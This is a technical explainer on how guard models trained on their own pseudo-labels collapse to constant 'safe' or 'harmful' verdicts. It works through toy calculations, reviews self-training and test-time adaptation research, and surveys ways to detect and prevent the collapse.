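# Safety classifiers trained on their own labels: how they collapse to trivial verdicts, and how to prevent and detect it

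## What self-labelling is and what a trivial verdict looks like

A guard model is a classifier that screens a language model's prompts or responses for harm. It learns from labelled examples, and because careful human labels are slow and expensive to get, developers often have a model write some of them. Self-labelling means training a model on labels produced by the model itself, or by an earlier or averaged copy of it. This is cheap and often works, but the classifier can end up giving every input the same answer, because a classifier that does so agrees perfectly with the labels it produces.

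Suppose a guard model screens 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. At the start it catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 benign ones. Its operator has no budget for human review, so the operator retrains the model using its own verdicts as labels. The 20 harmful conversations it missed enter the training data labelled "safe". The operator repeats this for several rounds, each time keeping only the model's most confident verdicts, nearly all of which are "safe". In the end the model calls all 10,000 conversations safe. Nothing in the training log looks wrong, because the model's verdicts match its labels every time.

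### The terms

A pseudo-label is a label that a model assigned and that training treats as correct. The teacher is the copy of the model that produces the labels. It can be the frozen starting model, a copy updated at intervals (once a round in the example), a moving average of recent versions, or the current model.

A trivial solution is an output rule that satisfies the training objective while ignoring the input. Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) describe an example from image classification in *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning*. If training can choose both the model and the labels, and no labels come from outside, giving every image the same arbitrary label minimises the loss. For a safety classifier, the trivial solution is to label every input "safe" or every input "harmful". Collapse is movement towards a trivial solution during training. It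 can be partial, leaving a model that strongly favours one verdict or has lost some of the features it used to rely on.

Training a classifier on its own labels does not always make it collapse. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) describe the usual loop in their survey *Self-Training*: a classifier trains on a small labelled set, assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled examples on which its confidence passes a threshold, adds them to the training set and trains again, until nothing remains to label. They point out that a classifier which pseudo-labelled everything in the first round would end up with the same performance it started with. So retraining the guard model once on all 10,000 verdicts need not hurt it much, because a flexible enough model just reproduces its own verdicts, including the mistakes. The drift in the example comes from repeatedly selecting verdicts by confidence,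 with no human labels left in the training set to counteract it.

### The confusion table

A confusion table counts the four combinations of truth and verdict. The table below shows these counts for the guard model at the start, a partly collapsed version, and the two constant verdicts. The counts are invented, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Benign, flagged | Benign, passed | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
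|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 198 | 9,702 | 80% | 2% | 28.8% | 42.3% | 97.8% |
| Partly collapsed | 30 | 70 | 10 | 9,890 | 30% | 0.1% | 75% | 42.9% | 99.2% |
| Always "safe" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0% | 99% |
| Always "harmful" | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful conversations that the model flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign ones that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate. It equals 2C / (2C + F + M), where C is the number of correct flags, F is the number of false flags, and M is the number of harmful conversations the model misses. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The base rate is the share of all conversations that are harmful (1%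 here), and the flag rate is the share that the model flags (2.78% at the start, zero after collapse).

Accuracy rises as the detector collapses, from 97.8% for the working model to 99% for the one that never flags anything, because harm is rare and "safe" is usually the correct verdict. F1 reveals the full collapse but barely changes in the partial one, where the model catches 30 harmful conversations instead of 80. It even rises slightly, because the model also raises far fewer false alarms. F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. The "always safe" model has an F1 of 99.5% if the positive class is "safe". Guard-model papers commonly use the harmful class; for instance, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports F1 for unsafe prompts.

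Equal true-positive and false-positive rates are the sign of a constant verdict. A rule that ignores its input flags harmful and benign conversations at the same rate, whether that rate is zero or 100%.

### Sixty years of learning from one's own output

Both the method and this failure are much older than guard models. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed an "untaught" machine that learned to detect an unknown pattern in noise by using its own output in place of a teacher. It never reached the optimal detector, but in any practical case it performed almost as well. Davisson and Schwartz (1970), in *Analysis of a decision-directed receiver with unknown priors*, studied a receiver that estimated how common each signal was from how often it had decided for that signal. A run of errors spoils the estimate, which causes more errors,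 and they proved that with two signals the estimate has a positive probability of running away to 0 or 1. This runaway is certain below a critical signal-to-noise ratio but quite improbable at even moderate ratios. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, brought self-training to language. To separate two senses of "plant", he used the seed words "life" and "manufacturing" to label about 2% of 7,538 examples, then let the classifier label the rest in rounds. Over twelve words the best version averaged 96.5% accuracy, against 96.1% for supervised training. Always choosing the more common sense would have scored 63.9%, so a collapse to a constant answer would have been obvious from the accuracy. He did warn that some strong cues could become entrenched for the wrong sense. Lee (2013) brought pseudo-labels to deep learning in *Pseudo-Label*, which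 *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) credits with the first such use in computer vision. Lee's network recomputed its pseudo-labels at every weight update, while the true labels stayed in the loss throughout. With 100 labelled digits, its error fell from 21.89% to 16.15%.

Of these, Davisson and Schwartz's receiver is the closest to the guard model that calls everything safe. Their result is for a simple detector in noise and can't be used to calculate how likely a neural classifier is to collapse. But it suggests checking how well the classifier separates harmful from benign content before training it on its own decisions.

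### Where a classifier's own output can enter

A classifier's output can be used in its own development as the training labels, as the rule for choosing which items to train on, as a reward, or as the labels for the test set. "Trained on its own labels" describes only the first of these uses, but the problem includes all four.

When a classifier is trained on its own outputs, its mistakes become its targets and the line between safe and harmful can move. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guard models, describes a mild version. The developers split the training data in two, trained guard models on one half and used those to label the other half. To find the boundary of a "controversial" category, they trained a strict and a loose model on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Changing the mix of labels was enough to shift how much the model tolerated, even though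 the definition of harm stayed the same. In self-labelling, the model sets that mix itself. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) is closer to the case in the example, since it trains guard models to score paraphrases of the same text alike, without additional human labels. It reports fewer flipped verdicts and, on average, better accuracy on a standard safety benchmark. The accuracy check is needed because a model that gives every text the same score is also perfectly consistent across paraphrases.

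A classifier that writes no labels can still do damage if it determines which items people review. Suppose the operator in the example hires reviewers but sends them only the 278 flagged conversations. Even if every label they write is correct, they never see the 20 missed conversations, so the next training set contains only the kinds of harm that the model already detects, and nobody can compute the true-positive rate. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which concerns accounting standards and not safety, shows how large the unreviewed part can get. Three language models labelled 20,000 pairs. The 11,161 pairs on which all three agreed were used for training, and human annotators saw only the other 8,839. This saves effort and keeps the training items out of the evaluation set. But if all three models make the same error on a pair, no human checks it, and the human-labelled test set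 cannot reveal the error.

Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise a score, called the reward, which can also come from the model's own output. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) studied language models that answer mathematics problems many times and earn reward for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. Because they earned this reward even when the majority was wrong, the models could raise their score by giving more uniform answers without becoming more accurate. They tended towards collapse. A guard model rewarded for agreeing with its own repeated verdicts would face the same incentive, though that is an inference from mathematics to safety.

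Errors from self-labelling are hardest to notice in the test set, because the model may be sound and the measurement wrong, or the reverse. The "always safe" model scores 100% accuracy against its own verdicts, and its true-positive rate is undefined because no test items are labelled harmful. Real cases are usually less extreme. *SafeDream* (2026), a detector meant to catch attacks early in a conversation, takes its labels from a majority vote of three other classifiers and applies the same threshold in training and evaluation. *SafeDream* excludes those three classifiers from its comparison, so no baseline is scored against its own vote, but the detector still gets credit for reproducing any errors they share.

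### Another model's labels

The three voters are separate systems, and training *SafeDream* on their labels does not change them. Many guard models learn this way, which differs from self-labelling even though both use pseudo-labels. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which detects unsafe reasoning in models that handle images and text, also relied on a vote of three models. The vote agreed with human experts on 97.06% of items, after the developers had excluded those on which the three models gave three different answers, which are presumably among the hardest. For *Protect* (2025), a set of guardrails for companies, a second model relabelled the training data and changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly by withdrawing flags. *Protect* treats these changes as corrections, but the 21% measures only disagreement, and a relabelling model biased towards "safe" would also withdraw many flags.

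A guard model trained on another model's labels can inherit all of that model's blind spots. If the labelling model never flags some category of harm, the guard model will not either. But the guard model's own mistakes do not compound from round to round, because they do not change the labels. This protection ends if the labelling model's next version trains on the guard model's verdicts, since the two models then form a self-labelling system. The Qwen3Guard procedure is an intermediate case, in which sibling models each label data they were not trained on.

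### Model collapse in generative models

"Model collapse" usually refers to the decline of generative models that train on their own text, rather than a classifier's collapse to a trivial verdict. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, trained two language models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on their own text for three rounds of a billion tokens each. When the smaller model generated its text without any prompt, its average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6. Its perplexity on the original training corpus, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, rose from 11.04 to 11.84. A single round on a billion tokens from the developers' regular training mix instead raised the benchmark average to 60.6, so the self-generated text caused the decline, not the extra training.

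In that kind of erosion, the model still gives different answers to different questions, but the answers are a little worse, and ordinary benchmarks show the loss. A classifier with two possible outputs has much less room to degrade gradually, and in the example its headline accuracy improves as it degrades.

The two phenomena are still related. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, derived exact results for repeated self-training in linear regression with more parameters than examples. The first model learns from noisy true labels, and each later one learns only from its predecessor's predictions on fresh inputs. Early rounds remove noise and can improve the predictions, but later rounds erode the signal. In their simplest setting, with one dominant direction in the data, the fraction of the true signal surviving t rounds is (s / (s + τ))^(t + 1), where s is the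 strength of that direction and τ is the ratio of parameters to examples, minus one. With s = 25 and twice as many parameters as examples, 96% of the signal survives the first fit, 65% survives ten rounds and 14% survives fifty. In the limit, the model predicts zero for every input, which is the regression counterpart of a constant verdict.

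## Checking whether a constant verdict satisfies the training objective

Before training a guard model on its own labels, a builder can check on paper whether the objective allows collapse. The builder replaces the model's output with a constant, such as "safe" with probability 1 for every conversation, calculates the loss, and compares it with the lowest value the loss can take. If the two are equal, the objective fails the check, because a collapsed classifier has as low a loss as a perfect one.

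A hard pseudo-label names a single class, with no degree of confidence. The usual loss on one item is -log q, where q is the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. If the current model writes the labels and gives "safe" a probability of 1 on every item, then every label is "safe", q is always 1, and the loss is 0, the minimum. A constant verdict can't reach 0 on the labels from the frozen teacher in the earlier example, where the starting model flagged 278 of 10,000 conversations. The best constant gives every conversation a 2.78% probability of harm, for an average loss of 0.127 (with natural logarithms), while a model that reproduces the labels reaches 0. But if the operator relabels the data after each round, a model that always answers "safe" produces only "safe" labels for the next round. The loop as a whole then fails the check, even though each round may pass it when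 checked separately.

Entropy minimisation trains a classifier on unlabelled inputs to make its own predictions more confident. For a binary classifier that gives probability p to "harmful", the entropy is -p log p - (1-p) log(1-p), which is highest, at 0.693, when p is one half and falls to 0 when p is 0 or 1. A model that is certain of the same verdict for every input therefore reaches the minimum, as Han, Na and Hwang (2025) point out in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) had already noted in *Tent* that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, so they optimised batches of predictions over parameters that all the inputs share. A constant verdict still satisfies the objective, since a batch of 64 certain predictions also has zero entropy.

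Other objectives reward agreement between two views of one input, such as two crops of an image or two paraphrases of a prompt. Any constant verdict satisfies these objectives, even an unsure one such as "harmful with probability 0.37", because both views always get the same output. A constant verdict also satisfies objectives that reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers.

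Including human labels in the loss penalizes a constant verdict. If the training set includes 50 harmful and 50 benign conversations with human labels, no constant verdict can bring the average loss on those 100 items below 0.693, while a good classifier can get close to zero. The unlabelled part of the loss can still outweigh this penalty if its weight is large enough, so the check has to use the full loss with its actual weights.

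### From a possible collapse to an actual one

A failed check shows that collapse is possible, but it doesn't show that training will cause it. Whether training causes it depends on which way each update moves the model, which is easy to derive for a binary classifier.

Let z be the logit, the raw score from which the classifier computes its probability of harm, p = 1 / (1 + e^(-z)). The classifier flags an item when z is above zero. The slope of the entropy with respect to p is log((1-p)/p), which equals -z, and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1-p). The slope of the entropy with respect to z is their product, -z p(1-p). Gradient descent moves against the slope, so each step changes z by the learning rate times z p(1-p). Positive logits rise and negative logits fall, whether or not the verdict is correct. The size of the slope is zero at z = 0, peaks when the model is about 82% confident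 (z near ±1.54) and shrinks as the model becomes certain. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues, 2021) gives the same 82% figure. With hard pseudo-labels, the size of the slope is one minus the model's confidence, so the labels the model is least sure of have the most influence.

If every item had its own logit, minimizing entropy would make each verdict more confident and change none of them. Verdicts change because items share parameters. Suppose 98 benign items have logit -1 and 2 harmful items have logit +1, so that every verdict is correct, and suppose training can adjust only a bias shared by all the logits. Each item pushes the bias towards its current verdict with a strength of 0.197. Averaged over the 100 items, the net push is 0.189 towards "safe", so at a learning rate of 0.1 the first step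 lowers the bias by 0.019. After 48 steps, the harmful items' logits fall below zero and their verdicts become "safe". The benign items' logits are then about -2, and the mean entropy has fallen from 0.58 to 0.37, so the training curve looks healthy. Accuracy has dropped only from 100% to 98%, but the true-positive rate has dropped from 100% to zero. Hard pseudo-labels, recomputed at every step, produce the same result in about 60 steps.

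Sharing parameters lets the majority label spread to the minority examples, even though Wang and colleagues offered it as the protection against a trivial solution.

The outcome in this example depends on where the items start and on the loss. If they start at -5 and +5, the bias still drifts towards "safe", but the classifier soon becomes so certain about the benign items that they hardly push the bias any further. The harmful items settle near +2.4 and stay flagged. Good separation between the classes can therefore stop the drift, as Davisson and Schwartz found for their receiver. Mummadi and colleagues consider the fading push a drawback, because the most confident predictions are usually the most trustworthy, and they propose losses whose push doesn't fade. Their "hard likelihood ratio" loss pushes equally at every level of confidence, and in this example it would take the harmful items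 from +5 to below zero in 53 steps. It therefore needs a second term that opposes collapse, which Mummadi and colleagues include.

The other change is to make half the items harmful. With logits at -1 and +1, the gradients from the two groups then cancel exactly, but the balance is unstable. A slight shift towards "safe" makes the classifier more confident about the benign items and less confident about the harmful ones. Below a logit magnitude of 1.54, the gradient grows with confidence, so the benign items now outweigh the harmful ones and the shift grows. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) reports the same kind of failure in a toy problem with two equally common, overlapping classes. Even starting from the best possible classifier, and with test data from the distribution it was built for, minimising entropy led to a classifier that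 always predicts class -1.

### Collapse in test-time adaptation

Most of the evidence of this in real networks comes from test-time adaptation, in which an image classifier keeps training after deployment on the unlabelled images it receives. None of it concerns guard models, but the training objectives are the same as those above.

Tent, the method that made entropy minimisation popular for this purpose, updates only the scales and shifts in a network's normalisation layers, which are less than 1% of its parameters. Wang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs from 1,000 classes, damaged by 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and fog. Tent reduced the error to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a version that only re-estimated the normalisation statistics. On a harder change, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from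 71.3% without adaptation to 79.8%.

*COME* (Zhang, Bian and colleagues, 2024) tested Tent on a stream of images with heavy snow. Accuracy improved briefly, then fell quickly, and the model ended in a trivial solution. Over the whole stream, Tent's accuracy was 10.5%, against 24.5% for the unadapted model. Average accuracy over all 15 corruptions hides this failure because it rose from 39.8% to 52.8% with Tent.

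Longer streams give collapse more time to develop. Han and colleagues adapted models to the 15 corruptions one after another without resetting them. For the first nine, training on pseudo-labels beat the unadapted model every time (45.7% error against 54.2% on the ninth). On the tenth, fog, the error jumped to 93.8%, and on the remaining five it stayed between 98.5% and 99.9%. With 1,000 equally common classes, a constant answer has an error of 99.9%. Checks that stopped after the ninth corruption would have missed the collapse.

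Published results also differ on which methods avoid collapse. In a similar sequence, Zhang and colleagues saw SAR, a method designed to prevent collapse, fall to 0.1% accuracy on fog. In Han and colleagues' comparison, SAR completed all 15 corruptions without collapsing, with a mean error of 45.2%. Both groups used the same network architecture and benchmark, but their unadapted models differed in accuracy, so they did not start from the same weights. Han and colleagues also say that entropy minimisation keeps its performance by using a low learning rate, which makes it adapt less. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a method will avoid collapse under slightly different settings.

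Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, offer an explanation of when collapse happens. They trained a network to separate tumour from normal tissue in slides from one hospital, adapted it to slides from another by entropy minimisation, and counted its verdicts on the fifth of the new slides they had held out from adaptation. Each hospital had nearly equal numbers of the two classes.

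| New hospital | Truly normal | Called normal before adaptation | Called normal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100% |

Adaptation corrected the skew in the milder case but turned it into a constant verdict in the more severe one. The same collapse happened with fog on ImageNet-C, where the unadapted model labelled 25.5% of foggy images "geyser", although only 0.2% were, and adaptation raised that share to 99.3%. Nielen and colleagues conclude that this skew, which they call prediction bias, is the root cause of collapse. In their account, the change of hospital pushes many tumour images across the decision boundary into the "normal" region, and entropy minimisation then pulls the merged group closer together.

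Their evidence for the mechanism is good, because a remedy aimed at the skew also removed the collapses. But calling the skew the "root cause" is too strong for a safety classifier. In the example with 98 benign items, the predicted share of harm equals the true share exactly, and the classifier still collapses because the traffic itself is imbalanced. If a guard model's flag rate matches the base rate, that rules out prediction bias on that data, but collapse is still possible.

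### Why self-training often helps first

The early gains in these runs are real, so a builder who looks only at the first few rounds will conclude that the method works. In the linear regression model of Wu and colleagues, the gains come from noise fading faster than signal. With twice as many parameters as examples, the squared error from the noise halves every round, so about 3% of it is left after five rounds. At the strength of 25 used earlier, 79% of the signal still remains at that point. The test error therefore falls and then rises, and the best stopping point is where it is lowest.

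The U appears only when the signal lies along a direction in which the data vary more than in the others. If the data vary equally in all directions, signal and noise shrink at the same rate, so self-training never removes mostly noise. Wu and colleagues also give a method for estimating the best stopping point from the data. Their proof for the method covers only their regression model, so there is no reason to expect it to locate the sudden drop in Han and colleagues' runs, which came at the tenth corruption after nine had gone well.

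Takahashi (2026), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, studies a case closer to a guard model, a linear classifier that separates two overlapping clusters. It learns first from a small labelled set and then from its own labels on successive batches of new data. Takahashi finds that the best settings depend on the number of rounds. With few rounds, it pays to use nearly hard labels, drop the unreliable ones and let the model change a lot each time. With many rounds, it pays to use soft labels, which keep the model's probability instead of rounding it to a verdict, and to make each update small. A soft label that equals the model's own prediction leaves almost nothing to correct, so the model moves only slightly per round, and Takahashi argues that many such small moves extract information from the new data with hardly any noise. (Entropy minimisation also uses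 the current probability as a soft label, but it changes the label together with the prediction. If training treats the label as fixed, a device called stop-gradient, the push derived above disappears.)

When the classes are close to balanced, self-training in this model performs nearly as well as supervised training on true labels. When one class is much rarer, it performs much worse than supervised training, though still better than the classifier trained on the labelled set alone. Takahashi attributes the shortfall to the bias, which after many rounds is out of proportion to the weights and puts the decision line in the wrong place. Two changes nearly close the gap: keeping the bias at its value in the initial classifier, and moving gradually from soft labels to hard ones. The results come from a non-rigorous statistical physics method.

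Freezing the bias would also have kept the classifier from collapsing in the 98-to-2 example, where the bias was the only parameter that could change. Freezing the final bias of a neural network gives weaker protection, because many other parameters, including the shifts in Tent's normalisation layers, can act as a bias and produce the same constant verdict.

### Filtering by confidence

The most common remedy is to leave out the items on which the model is unsure. Zhang and colleagues tried this, tuning a threshold by hand so that the model was updated only on the lowest-entropy images. The model improved briefly but still collapsed.

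The bias example suggests why. As the bias drifts towards "safe", the model becomes more confident on benign items and less confident on harmful ones. A confidence filter therefore discards the harmful items first, although they are the only ones countering the drift. Filtering works better when something also keeps the model close to its starting point. EATA, which adds a penalty for changing parameters that mattered on the original data, scored 61.8% on the snow images on which Tent scored 10.5%. Nielen and colleagues add that thresholds need tuning for each dataset and model and that filtering wastes data. In their tests, DeYO, which uses a more elaborate filter, lowered balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on each class) on one tumour dataset from 86.6% to 76.1%.

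COME lets the model assign a share of belief to "don't know" as well as to the known classes, and limits how far adaptation can reduce that share below its starting level. A prediction that was uncertain before adaptation therefore can't become certain afterwards. Together, the two changes raised Tent's accuracy on its worst corruption from 10.6% to 51.7%. The limit alone raised it to 25.5%, and the "don't know" option alone didn't improve it.

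Han and colleagues' method, Ranked Entropy Minimization, uses the input to judge how uncertain the model should be. It hides the parts of an image most likely to contain the object, trains the model to give similar answers whether more or less is hidden, and penalises it if hiding more does not raise the entropy. Mean error over the 15 corruptions fell to 39.2%, from 55.8% without adaptation, and the model did not collapse. With a positive margin in the ranking penalty, a constant output no longer brings the loss to zero. Training can still get stuck at a constant output given with complete certainty, because the gradient of the entropy is zero there, so a builder should compute the gradient at that output as well as the loss.

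The method assumes that hiding the object makes predictions less accurate and less certain, and Han and colleagues concede that this has no rigorous proof. The assumption looks doubtful for a guard model. Hiding the dangerous words in a harmful prompt can leave a harmless prompt, and a confident "safe" would then be correct.

### Matching the entropy distribution

Bar and colleagues propose keeping the model's confidence at its original level instead of raising it. They record the distribution of the model's prediction entropies on unlabelled data of the original kind. During deployment, they test for a change by placing imaginary bets that the new entropies differ from the recorded ones, and a growing stake is evidence of a change. The method then adjusts the model until the entropies follow the recorded distribution again. If nothing has changed, the adjustment is close to zero. On the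 most severe ImageNet-C corruptions, the method raised one network's average accuracy from 51.65% to 67.36%, compared with 62.21% for Tent. On a second network, Tent lowered accuracy from 31.44% to 25.46%, while entropy matching raised it to 38.90%.

This objective passes the constant-output check, because one repeated entropy can't match a spread of recorded values. It fails a stricter check that keeps the model's confidence on every item and changes only the verdict. Replacing each logit z with -|z| turns every flag into "safe" but leaves every entropy, and therefore the loss, unchanged. COME's objective fails in the same way, since swapping the scores for "safe" and "harmful" leaves it unchanged. Any loss that depends only on the model's confidence is the same for a correct classifier as for one that is equally confident and always says "safe". Methods that use such a loss can make collapse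 less likely, but an always-"safe" classifier still satisfies their objective.

Bar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can also raise an alarm, and trigger unnecessary adaptation, when the class mix changes but the classes themselves stay the same. A wave of attacks on a chatbot, for example, might raise the share of harmful inputs from 1% to 10%. If the guard model is less sure about attacks, the method would train it to be as confident as it was before the wave, with no information about which verdicts are right.

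### Matching an assumed class mix

A term that penalises the wrong proportion of verdicts can distinguish "safe" from "harmful". Mummadi and colleagues keep a running average of the model's predicted probabilities over recent batches and penalise its Kullback-Leibler divergence from a target mix. This divergence is the sum over classes of a × log(a/b), where a is the model's average share for a class and b is the target share. They state that this assumes knowledge of the class mix. When the target is uniform, the term simply encourages varied predictions, which suits ImageNet because all its classes are equally common.

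It doesn't suit safety traffic. The table gives the penalty for five sets of fully confident verdicts on 10,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful.

| Verdicts | Penalty with a 50/50 target | Penalty with a 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| Flags exactly the 100 harmful | 0.637 | 0 |
| Flags 100 at random | 0.637 | 0 |
| Flags 5,000, including the 100 harmful | 0 | 1.614 |
| Always "safe" | 0.693 | 0.010 |
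| Always "harmful" | 0.693 | 4.605 |

With a 50/50 target, a perfect classifier receives almost the same penalty as one that has collapsed. To bring the penalty to zero, the model has to flag 5,000 conversations, at least 4,900 of them benign. Its false-positive rate is then at least 49.5%, up from 2% in the original guard model, and its precision is at most 2%.

The correct 1% target removes the pressure to raise false alarms, but it does little to prevent the more likely collapse to "always safe". That verdict adds a penalty of only 0.010, which a modest gain in confidence could offset elsewhere in the loss. A model that flags 100 conversations at random incurs no penalty, because the penalty depends only on how many conversations it flags.

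Nielen and colleagues weight the loss without setting a target. They divide each item's entropy by the share of predictions in the same class, so that each predicted class has equal total weight. In the 98-to-2 example, each flagged item would count 49 times as much as an unflagged one. This would remove the initial drift, but the balance would be as unstable as in the 50/50 case. A confident constant verdict still has zero loss. On the hospital slides, the method raised average balanced accuracy from 87.4% to 96.5%, while Tent reached 87.9% and collapsed on a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs.

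Those slides were half tumour and half normal, and the remedy depends on a good estimate of how often the model predicts each class. When Nielen and colleagues let a single class dominate each batch of ImageNet-C images, accuracy with the default settings fell from 64.4% to 42.2%, close to the unadapted network's 39.8%. With the estimate averaged over more batches, accuracy fell only to 56.2%. A guard model would face this problem constantly, because at a base rate of 1%, about 72% of random batches of 32 conversations contain no harmful ones.

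An operator who wants to use the true class mix must also estimate it. Estimating it from the classifier's own flag rate can cause the same runaway as in Davisson and Schwartz's receiver. The estimate requires a random sample of traffic labeled by another source, and those labels also show which verdicts were wrong.

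## Keeping a learner that predicts its own representations from collapsing

Some methods train well on objectives that fail the constant-output check. The best-known examples come from self-predictive learning, in which a network learns to predict its own representation of a related or later input. Researchers use it for images and for agents in simulated worlds, and none of the experiments below involves a guard model. But its protection against collapse comes from how training updates the model, and someone building a guard model could try to copy that.

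An encoder Φ turns an input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and each number is a feature. A predictor P, usually a smaller map than the encoder, takes the representation of one input x and is trained to output the representation of another input y, such as the next frame of a game or another crop of the same photograph. The loss is the average of ‖P(Φ(x)) − Φ(y)‖², the squared distance between the prediction and its target.

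This loss is zero if the encoder gives every input the same representation and the predictor returns it unchanged. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, compare self-predictive learning with the usual way of learning how valuable a situation is. Both train a model on its own predictions, but in the usual method each target also includes a reward from the environment. In self-predictive learning, the target comes entirely from the model.

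### What stop-gradient changes

An ordinary update reduces the loss by moving the prediction and the target towards each other. Suppose the prediction is 1 and the target is 0, so the loss is 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent on both numbers moves the prediction to 0.8 and the target to 0.2. Stop-gradient leaves the initial loss at 1 but treats the target as fixed when computing the gradient, so the update still moves the prediction to 0.8 but doesn't directly move the target.

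Stop-gradient changes the direction of the update but not the value of the loss. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (Hong, 2026) proves this for a loss based on the cosine between prediction and target. That loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the two point the same way, and a constant nonzero representation achieves this with or without stop-gradient. The constant solution is also a stationary point, because the prediction error there is zero and the encoder receives no gradient. If stop-gradient prevents collapse, it does so by keeping training from reaching that solution.

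### Why the features stay distinct

Tang and colleagues found conditions under which this works exactly. They study an environment with a finite number of states. The encoder Φ is a table with one row per state and one column per feature, and the predictor P is a matrix. Training alternates between finding the best P for the current Φ and changing Φ slightly, with a stop-gradient on the target.

To prove this, let A = ΦP be the table of predictions for all states, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to A when the target is held fixed.

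1. Because P is optimal, no small change to it can reduce the loss, which means that ΦᵀG = 0.
2. The encoder moves against its own slope, so its rate of change is −GPᵀ. Stop-gradient removes the other term, which would have come through the target.
3. Multiplying that rate of change by Φᵀ gives −ΦᵀGPᵀ, which is zero by step 1.
4. The rate of change of ΦᵀΦ is the quantity in step 3 plus its transpose, so it is zero too.

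The diagonal of ΦᵀΦ contains the squared lengths of the feature columns, and the other entries give the angles between them. Both stay fixed throughout training because, with an optimal predictor, rescaling or mixing the current features can't reduce the loss any further, so any remaining update to the encoder is at right angles to all of them. The columns can therefore only rotate together, which means that two features that start out different can't become the same and no feature can shrink to zero.

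The result depends on these assumptions:

- The encoder is a lookup table and the predictor is linear.
- The predictor is exactly optimal for the current encoder at every moment.
- No gradient passes through the target.
- The encoder changes continuously, in infinitely small steps.
- Both updates use the exact average loss over the same distribution of states, without sampling noise.
- Nothing else moves the encoder, such as weight decay or a second loss.

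Tang and colleagues extend the proof from squared error to absolute error and a slightly modified cosine loss. They don't need to assume for the proof that features start at right angles, that states are equally common or that transitions are symmetric. They add those assumptions later to work out what the features come to represent.

Tang and colleagues tested the roles of the optimal predictor and stop-gradient on 100 randomly generated environments, with 20 states by default, using two features that started at right angles. With an optimal predictor, stop-gradient and a small learning rate, the features stayed close to right angles. When they let gradients flow through the target, or added random noise to the optimal predictor, the features began to line up. More noise produced more collapse, and so did larger learning rates, even when the total distance travelled was the same. Real training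 always uses finite steps and an imperfect predictor, so it only approximates the conditions of the theorem.

### A feature can keep its length and become constant

A classifier fails when the rows of the table become equal, because then every input gets the same output. The theorem protects only the columns, and with a single feature it allows the rows to become equal. In an appendix, Tang and colleagues find the resting points for a two-state environment with a 90% chance of staying in the same state. The calculation below applies their equation to a similar case and follows the training from start to finish.

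Suppose an environment has two equally common states and stays in its current state with probability 0.8. The encoder has one feature, which is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, so it tells the two states apart. The best predictor multiplies the feature by 0.8. From state 2 it predicts 0, but the next value is 1 a fifth of the time, so the prediction is too low by 0.2 on average. The encoder therefore raises the feature in state 2 at a rate of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. In state 1 the prediction of 0.8 is right on average, so the feature stays at 1 at first.

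A feature of length 1 can be written as (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is its angle. Under Tang and colleagues' equation, θ then changes at a rate of 0.2 cos 2θ × (0.8 + 0.2 sin 2θ). This rate is positive from 0° until θ reaches 45°, where the two values are equal. In the table, time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Time | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 | Length | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
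| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Limit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |

The feature ends at (1, 1)/√2, where its two values are equal and it carries no information about the state, even though every assumption of the theorem holds and its length never changes. It avoids this only if the two values start exactly opposite, and even the slightest deviation from that causes the same drift.

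The cause is general. Tang and colleagues show that when transitions are symmetric, the features tend to move towards the patterns whose eigenvalues in the transition matrix are largest in absolute value, which are the easiest to predict one step ahead. A constant is the easiest pattern to predict, and it has eigenvalue 1 in every transition matrix. A model with many features can use one direction to represent the constant and still learn from the rest. In the two-state example, adding a second feature that starts at (0, 1) stops the drift completely, because the two feature columns already span the whole two-dimensional space.

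The drift isn't inevitable in every environment. Another of Tang and colleagues' examples has two states that swap with probability 0.9. A feature that starts near (1, −1)/√2 stops at about (1.00, −0.06), where the best predictor is zero and the encoder therefore gets no update. The states remain distinguishable, but only because learning has stalled at a poor prediction.

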